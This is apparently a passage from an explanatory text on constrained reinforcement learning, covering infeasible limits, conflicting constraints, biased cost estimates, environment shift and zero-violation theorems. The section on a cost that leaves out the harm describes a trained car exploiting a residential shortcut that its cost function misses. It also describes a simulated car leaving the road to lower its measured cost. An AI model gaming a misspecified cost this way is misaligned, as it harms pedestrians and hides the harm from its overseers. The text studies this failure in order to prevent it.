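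Testing at a single limit isn't enough to compare the methods, because some work badly at zero and others don't accept a limit. Researchers could train each method at several limits, including zero, or vary the safety bias for SB-TRPO. They could then plot reward against violations and compare violations at equal reward. The plot should include a robot that stands still, since a method that is no more useful than that hasn't solved the task.

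After training, researchers would freeze each policy and test it on new episodes. Ramanujam and colleagues found large gaps between training and evaluation costs for several methods, so training curves aren't a reliable substitute for these tests. Researchers would report the average cost compared with the limit, the share of episodes with any violation, how far costs exceeded the limit during training, and the worst run.

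The test would also need many more training runs. On Car Circle, the standard deviation between runs in the share of safe episodes was 26 percentage points for TRPO-Lagrangian and 1 point for SB-TRPO. With that much variation, researchers would need more than 50 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level.

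## When constraint satisfaction fails

A better training method only sometimes fixes a policy that breaks its limit. The limit may be impossible to meet, or several limits may conflict. Training may also rely on wrong cost estimates, the environment may have changed since training, or the cost may leave out the harm that people care about. These problems produce different symptoms, so engineers should identify the cause before they change the algorithm.

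### A limit that no policy can meet

In the one-decision car example, even driving slowly, at a cost of 0.1, breaks a limit of 0.05. With a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero and $\eta=10$, the car drives fast for four rounds, and the multiplier rises by 3.5 each round. When it reaches 14, the car starts to drive slowly. The cost is still 0.05 above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising by 0.5 per round indefinitely and has passed 500 by round 1,000.

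The runaway multiplier causes problems even though the car is now as safe as it can be. It magnifies every error in the estimated cost. At a multiplier of 500, a chance difference of 0.001 between the estimated costs of two routes counts as much as half a unit of reward. The multiplier also comes down slowly. If an engineer notices the mistake in round 1,000 and raises the limit to 0.2, the multiplier falls by only 1 per round, and the car drives slowly for about 500 more rounds. Capping the multiplier reduces both problems, though it can't make the limit achievable.

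The usual theorems exclude this case. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which analyses multipliers for teams of agents with shared limits, assumes that some policy $\pi_0$ meets every limit with a margin of at least $\delta$. The margin puts a ceiling on the right price. When the duality gap is zero, no policy's Lagrangian at the right price $\lambda^*$ exceeds the best reward within the limit, $J^*$. The Lagrangian of $\pi_0$ is at least $J(\pi_0)+\lambda^*\delta$, so

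$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\pi_0)}{\delta}.$$

With the original limit of 0.2, driving slowly has a margin of 0.1, so the upper bound on the multiplier is $(7.33-6)/0.1=13.3$, which equals the optimal multiplier. An engineer wouldn't know $J^*$ in advance but might know that every policy earns between 6 and 10. If some policy had a margin of 0.1, the optimal multiplier would be at most $4/0.1=40$, so a multiplier that keeps rising past 40 suggests that no policy has that margin.

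The dual function can even prove that a limit is impossible. With the limit at 0.05, it is

$$D(\lambda)=\max(10-0.35\lambda,\ 6-0.05\lambda),$$

which is 5.3 at a price of 14. $D$ is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, but every policy earns at least 6, so no feasible policy exists. In a large problem, training finds only an approximately best policy at each price, so a low value of $D$ is a warning and not a proof.

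The obvious remedy for a limit that cannot be met is to relax it. If it cannot be met only in some situations, engineers can instead decide in advance which requirement to violate in those situations. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, trained a simulated car to copy a driver's actions under two constraints. One limited total acceleration, and the other required the car to brake hard enough when a pedestrian suddenly appeared.

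Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian is 8 metres ahead. The car has to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared to stop in time, but its acceleration limit is 4. If it brakes at 5.1, about halfway between the two, it exceeds the limit and still hits the pedestrian at about 4 metres per second.

Andrews and colleagues avoid such compromises by giving each constraint its own squared penalty and letting the acceleration penalty shrink relative to the pedestrian penalty. They prove that training then meets the pedestrian constraint, breaks the acceleration limit as little as possible, and copies the driver as closely as those two priorities allow. In their test, the car trained this way never hit the pedestrian. It hit the pedestrian in 14% of runs when both constraints had equal weight and in 31% when only the acceleration limit applied. The driver it copied hit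 the pedestrian in 18%. The proof applies only to convex problems, which excludes training a neural network, and only if the top-ranked constraint can be met on its own.

### Limits that pull against each other

Training can also fail to meet several limits even though some policy would meet them all. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. At one point in training, the policy change needed to stay in the lane is almost the same as the one needed to avoid a collision, but nearly opposite to the one needed to keep up speed. The paper calls two limits redundant when the cosine of the angle between their cost gradients is above a chosen threshold, and conflicting when it is below a negative threshold.

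Conflicting gradients largely cancel when training adds them up. Suppose the best change for staying in the lane is $(-1,\,0)$, which only reduces speed, and the best change for meeting the minimum speed is $(0.96,\,0.28)$, which raises speed and smooths the steering. Their sum is $(-0.04,\,0.28)$, so when both limits are broken, the combined gradient is only 28% as large as either one alone. Smoother steering would help with both limits, but noise in either gradient can easily hide such a small signal. Raising both penalty weights doesn't help much, because it magnifies the noise as well. Yao and colleagues found that agents in this position tended to stay close to their starting policy.

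Redundant limits cause the opposite problem. Training counts one danger twice and can make the policy too cautious to learn the task.

Their method, Gradient Shaping, changes how a multiplier method combines the cost gradients.

1. Put the cost gradients in random order and keep the first one.
2. Go through the others, keeping each one only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any gradient already kept.
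3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random, and multiply it by the number kept divided by the total number of limits.
4. Use the result in the policy update in place of the sum of all the cost gradients.

This largely prevents double counting. With two redundant limits and a third that is independent of both, the redundant pair gets the same average weight as the third limit alone. It doesn't remove conflicts in the same way. If the only two limits conflict, each guides half of the updates, so their effects still cancel over many updates. But each update follows one limit at half strength, so the policy keeps moving and may reach a region where the limits no longer conflict.

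Yao and colleagues tested the method on robots that had to stay inside a boundary and keep their speed between a minimum and a maximum. They scaled the costs so every limit was 1, and reported the highest of the three costs. The table gives averages over four learning algorithms on Car-Circle.

| How training combines the cost gradients | Reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Shaping | 197 | 0.72 |
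| Adds them all up | 22 | 2.94 |
| Picks one at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| Uses the most violated limit | 5 | 2.73 |

Picking a gradient at random recovered the reward but exceeded the limits. Gradient Shaping did less well on Car-Goal, a navigation task with the same kinds of limits. Its worst cost was 0.98, but its reward was only 2.2, while random choice had a worst cost of 1.93 and a reward of 9.8.

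The convergence theorem's error bound also includes a term that grows with the number of gradients the method discards and doesn't shrink with more training. Engineers therefore need to check every limit separately after training.

Strongly negative cosine similarities between constraint gradients and a simultaneous rise in several Lagrange multipliers together suggest that the limits conflict. To test whether the limits are compatible, engineers can remove the reward and train the policy only to reduce its largest excess over any limit. If that excess falls to zero, the limits are compatible. If it doesn't, they may be incompatible, or the search may have been too weak to find a policy that meets them all.

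### Costs that training estimates badly

If one episode in 10,000 has a violation, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains none about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.905$. If only violations have a cost, such a batch gives no cost gradient, and the update follows reward alone. In the other batches, the estimated violation rate is at least ten times the true rate.

Sampling noise can hide a policy that is far over its limit. If the limit is one violation in 5,000 episodes and the true rate is one in 1,000, about 37% of 1,000-episode batches will still contain no violation. Final tests have the same weakness. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

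More data reduces noise, but it doesn't necessarily remove bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces one bias to choosing actions with a low estimated cost during training. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.15, so that action looks safe under a limit of 0.2. The critic then uses the low estimate to calculate the cost of the previous state, which spreads the error to earlier states.

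Raising the penalty weight does not reliably fix the problem, because an action with an estimated cost of zero receives no penalty at any weight. The paper's method stores the high-cost regions that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost there.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in cost matter more than errors in reward. Reward estimates only need to put actions in the right order, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Cost estimates also need the right size, because training compares them with a fixed limit. The paper deals with agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and so can't correct a bad estimate by trying the action. It trains several critics and uses

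$$\hat Q_C=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

If five critics estimate 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25 for an action, their mean of 0.16 is within a limit of 0.2. Adding one standard deviation ($k=1$) raises the estimate to 0.21, so the action fails. This caution also rules out some safe policies, and it works only where the critics disagree. Critics that learn from the same data may all miss a danger that the data doesn't contain.

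In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) search for such dangers deliberately. They use sampled runs to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. A wide gap between the bounds can mean that the policy reaches states it has rarely visited. They mark out a region of states that passes a strict safety test and a larger one that passes a lenient test. A generative network then produces states that pass only the lenient test, and the policy trains on those. Prashant and Easwaran report that this narrows the gap much more than adding random disturbances or random actions.

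Prashant and Easwaran's bounds assume that the sampled runs represent those the policy will produce in use. This may be the hardest assumption to justify on a public road, though they call it trivial.

### A world that differs from training

Suppose that rain raises the cost of a fast trip from 0.4 to 0.6 and the cost of a slow one from 0.1 to 0.15. The car that drives fast on one trip in three now has an average cost of 0.3, which is 50% above its limit of 0.2, even though its training went perfectly.

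In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) require the limit to hold under every model in a chosen set. If the set includes rain, the car may drive fast on only one trip in nine, and its reward falls from 7.33 to 6.44, even on dry days.

Finding such a policy is harder in a large problem because the worst model depends on the policy. The worst model for reward may also differ from the worst model for safety. Traffic jams might reduce reward most, while ice adds the most danger. Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) therefore searches for the model that gives the current policy the least reward and takes a trust-region step to raise reward there. Then it searches for the model in which the policy does worst on the constraint and projects the policy back to the limit, as PCPO does.

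In two of three small test problems, RCPO met the constraint while PCPO broke it. In the third, both met it, but RCPO earned more reward. When Sun and colleagues added noise to Point-Gather, RCPO stayed within the limit and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO. The proved bound on violations is even looser than CPO's. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, it allows an excess of at least 300,000, although the largest possible total is 100.

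Robust training protects only against the changes included in its set of models. A set with wet and dry roads doesn't cover worn brakes. A very wide set can also make the limit impossible to meet. If ice raises the cost of even a slow trip to 0.25, no policy meets a limit of 0.2 under every model.

The alternative is to keep learning as the world changes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* with a simulated robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the cost was its tilt in degrees. The cost under CPO jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Learning a new task had apparently overwritten what the policy had learned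 about the mug.

Their own method, Safe EWC, tries to prevent this kind of forgetting. After each task it estimates how important each parameter $\theta_i$ was, and then penalises later changes to it by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the estimated importance and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty. It also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

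| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 89% | 112,000 |
| CPO | 85% | 69,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 56,000 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,000 |
| PID controller | 1% | 18,000 |

Safe EWC avoided the jumps in cost, but it rarely finished a task. It did better with two running robots that lost and regained legs. On the four-legged robot, Safe EWC had a total cost of 312, compared with 886 for CPO, and earned almost the same reward.

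These tests don't show that protecting old parameters kept costs low. Without the cost penalty, protection reduced cost only slightly on one running robot and increased it on the other. Coursey and colleagues didn't test the cost penalty without the protection, so the penalty may explain most of the benefit. They also supplied every method with a signal when the task changed, whereas a robot in use would have to detect the change itself.

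A jump in measured cost just after a change is the clearest warning sign, but by then the harm may already have happened. No method in these tests combined low cost with reliable success on the robot arm, so the more cautious response to an unexpected change is to stop learning during operation. The machine can switch to a slow, simple controller until engineers have retrained and retested the policy.

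### A cost that leaves out the harm

Suppose the car discovers a short cut through a residential street. The short cut earns a reward of 9 and has a measured cost of 0.1, because the measured cost counts only danger to other vehicles. Its true cost, which includes danger to pedestrians, is 0.5. The measured costs of ordinary fast and slow trips are correct.

A training method that never finds the short cut ends with the old policy, which earns 7.33 at a true cost of 0.2. A better method finds a policy that takes the short cut on two trips out of three and drives fast on the third. That policy earns 9.33 at a measured cost of 0.2, but its true cost is 0.47. Better optimisation has more than doubled the true cost, and the cost curve shows no problem. The only clue is that reward rose by 2 with no rise in measured cost, which should prompt somebody to check how the car drives. Similarly, the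 simulated car learned to leave the road because doing so carried a lower cost than a collision.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it only moves the problem of alignment, or making an agent behave as its user intends, because somebody still has to write the cost function, which can be wrong in the same ways as a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can be learned from human judgements. They also conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn and reuse when they are kept separate from the description of the task. For example, a cost for hitting a person applies whichever product an agent is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is little help with another.

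The reply is persuasive about convenience, because an engineer who finds an omission can correct the cost function once and use it for many tasks. But learned harm scores, such as those used for language models, also contain errors, and reusing a cost function doesn't ensure that safe behaviour transfers to a new task. The CPO agent still knocked the coffee mug when the task changed, although the mug's cost was the same in every task.

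Improving the policy update can't reveal a harm that the cost function leaves out. The best remedy is to compare the measured cost with accident reports and people's reviews of recorded trips, and to correct the cost function when they don't match.

### What zero-violation theorems assume

Some theorems guarantee that no policy breaks a limit at any point in training. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds with high probability for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their result requires the agent to already know a policy that meets every limit with room to spare, as well as that policy's costs. They suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as this policy in a car.

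For each new policy, the algorithm calculates the highest cost $U$ that is consistent with the data so far. If $U$ exceeds the limit $d$, it runs the known safe policy, whose cost is $c_0$, with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-d}{U-c_0},$$

and the new policy otherwise. With $U=0.3$, a limit of 0.2 and a safe policy that costs 0.1, $\psi$ is one half. The expected cost is then at most $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.1=0.2$.

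"Zero violation" therefore refers to the expected cost of this random choice, and a single episode can still have a high cost. Before the first episode there is no data, so $U$ is the highest possible cost. If that is 1 in the car example, $\psi$ is about 0.89, and the car has an 11% chance of making its first trip entirely at random. The per-step version of the theorem also limits only the expected cost of each step.

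Learning can also be extremely slow. For example, a problem might have 100 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a safe policy whose total cost is 1 below the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proved bound then requires about $4\times10^{16}$ episodes to bring the error in the paper's combined measure of reward below 1.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can measure them by running that policy repeatedly, and the guarantee still holds. If it knows only that a safe policy exists, it must first find one, and the algorithm treats this search as a game between two players. One player chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the excess costs, and the other puts more weight on the costs that exceed their limits most. The policies used during the search may be unsafe.

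Li, Shu and colleagues prove that the total violation is bounded by a constant that doesn't grow with the length of training, though it can still be very large. In the same example, the phase could last hundreds of millions of episodes according to the bound.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. They note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. They assume a starting model with a known bound $B$ on its error, and a policy that is safe under every system within that bound. Their method draws many possible models and requires each new policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them.

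The number of models the proof requires grows very quickly with $B$. With a four-dimensional state and 95% confidence, it is at least 8,900 for $B=2$ and about 200 million for $B=3$. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, including on a real robot, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

Both results protect against estimation error during learning, but not against limits that are impossible to satisfy, changes in the environment that the assumptions exclude, or a wrong cost function.

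### Which failures better optimisation can cure

The table shows how each failure typically affects the four approaches, and whether a better training algorithm could fix it.

| Failure | Adjustable price | Limited updates | Changed direction | Run-time filter | Can better optimisation cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy meets the limit | The price rises forever | Recovery steps never end | CRPO takes only cost steps | May find no safe action | No. People have to relax or rank the limits, or change the machine |
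| Compatible limits block one another | Their pulls on the policy cancel | Progress may be very slow | Gradient Shaping can break the deadlock | May find no action that satisfies every rule | Yes |
| Cost estimates are wrong | Measured costs correct average errors but not blind spots | The same error can recur at every update | The step may point the wrong way | Unsafe actions may pass the check | Partly. Rare harms also require more data or a deliberate search |
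| The world has changed | The price reacts only after cost rises | A robust version covers foreseen changes | The gradients may be out of date | The filter's model may be out of date | Partly, for changes that engineers foresaw |
| The cost leaves out the harm | Training enforces the wrong limit | Training enforces the wrong limit | Training reduces the wrong cost | Helps only if its own rules cover the harm | No, and it can increase the harm |
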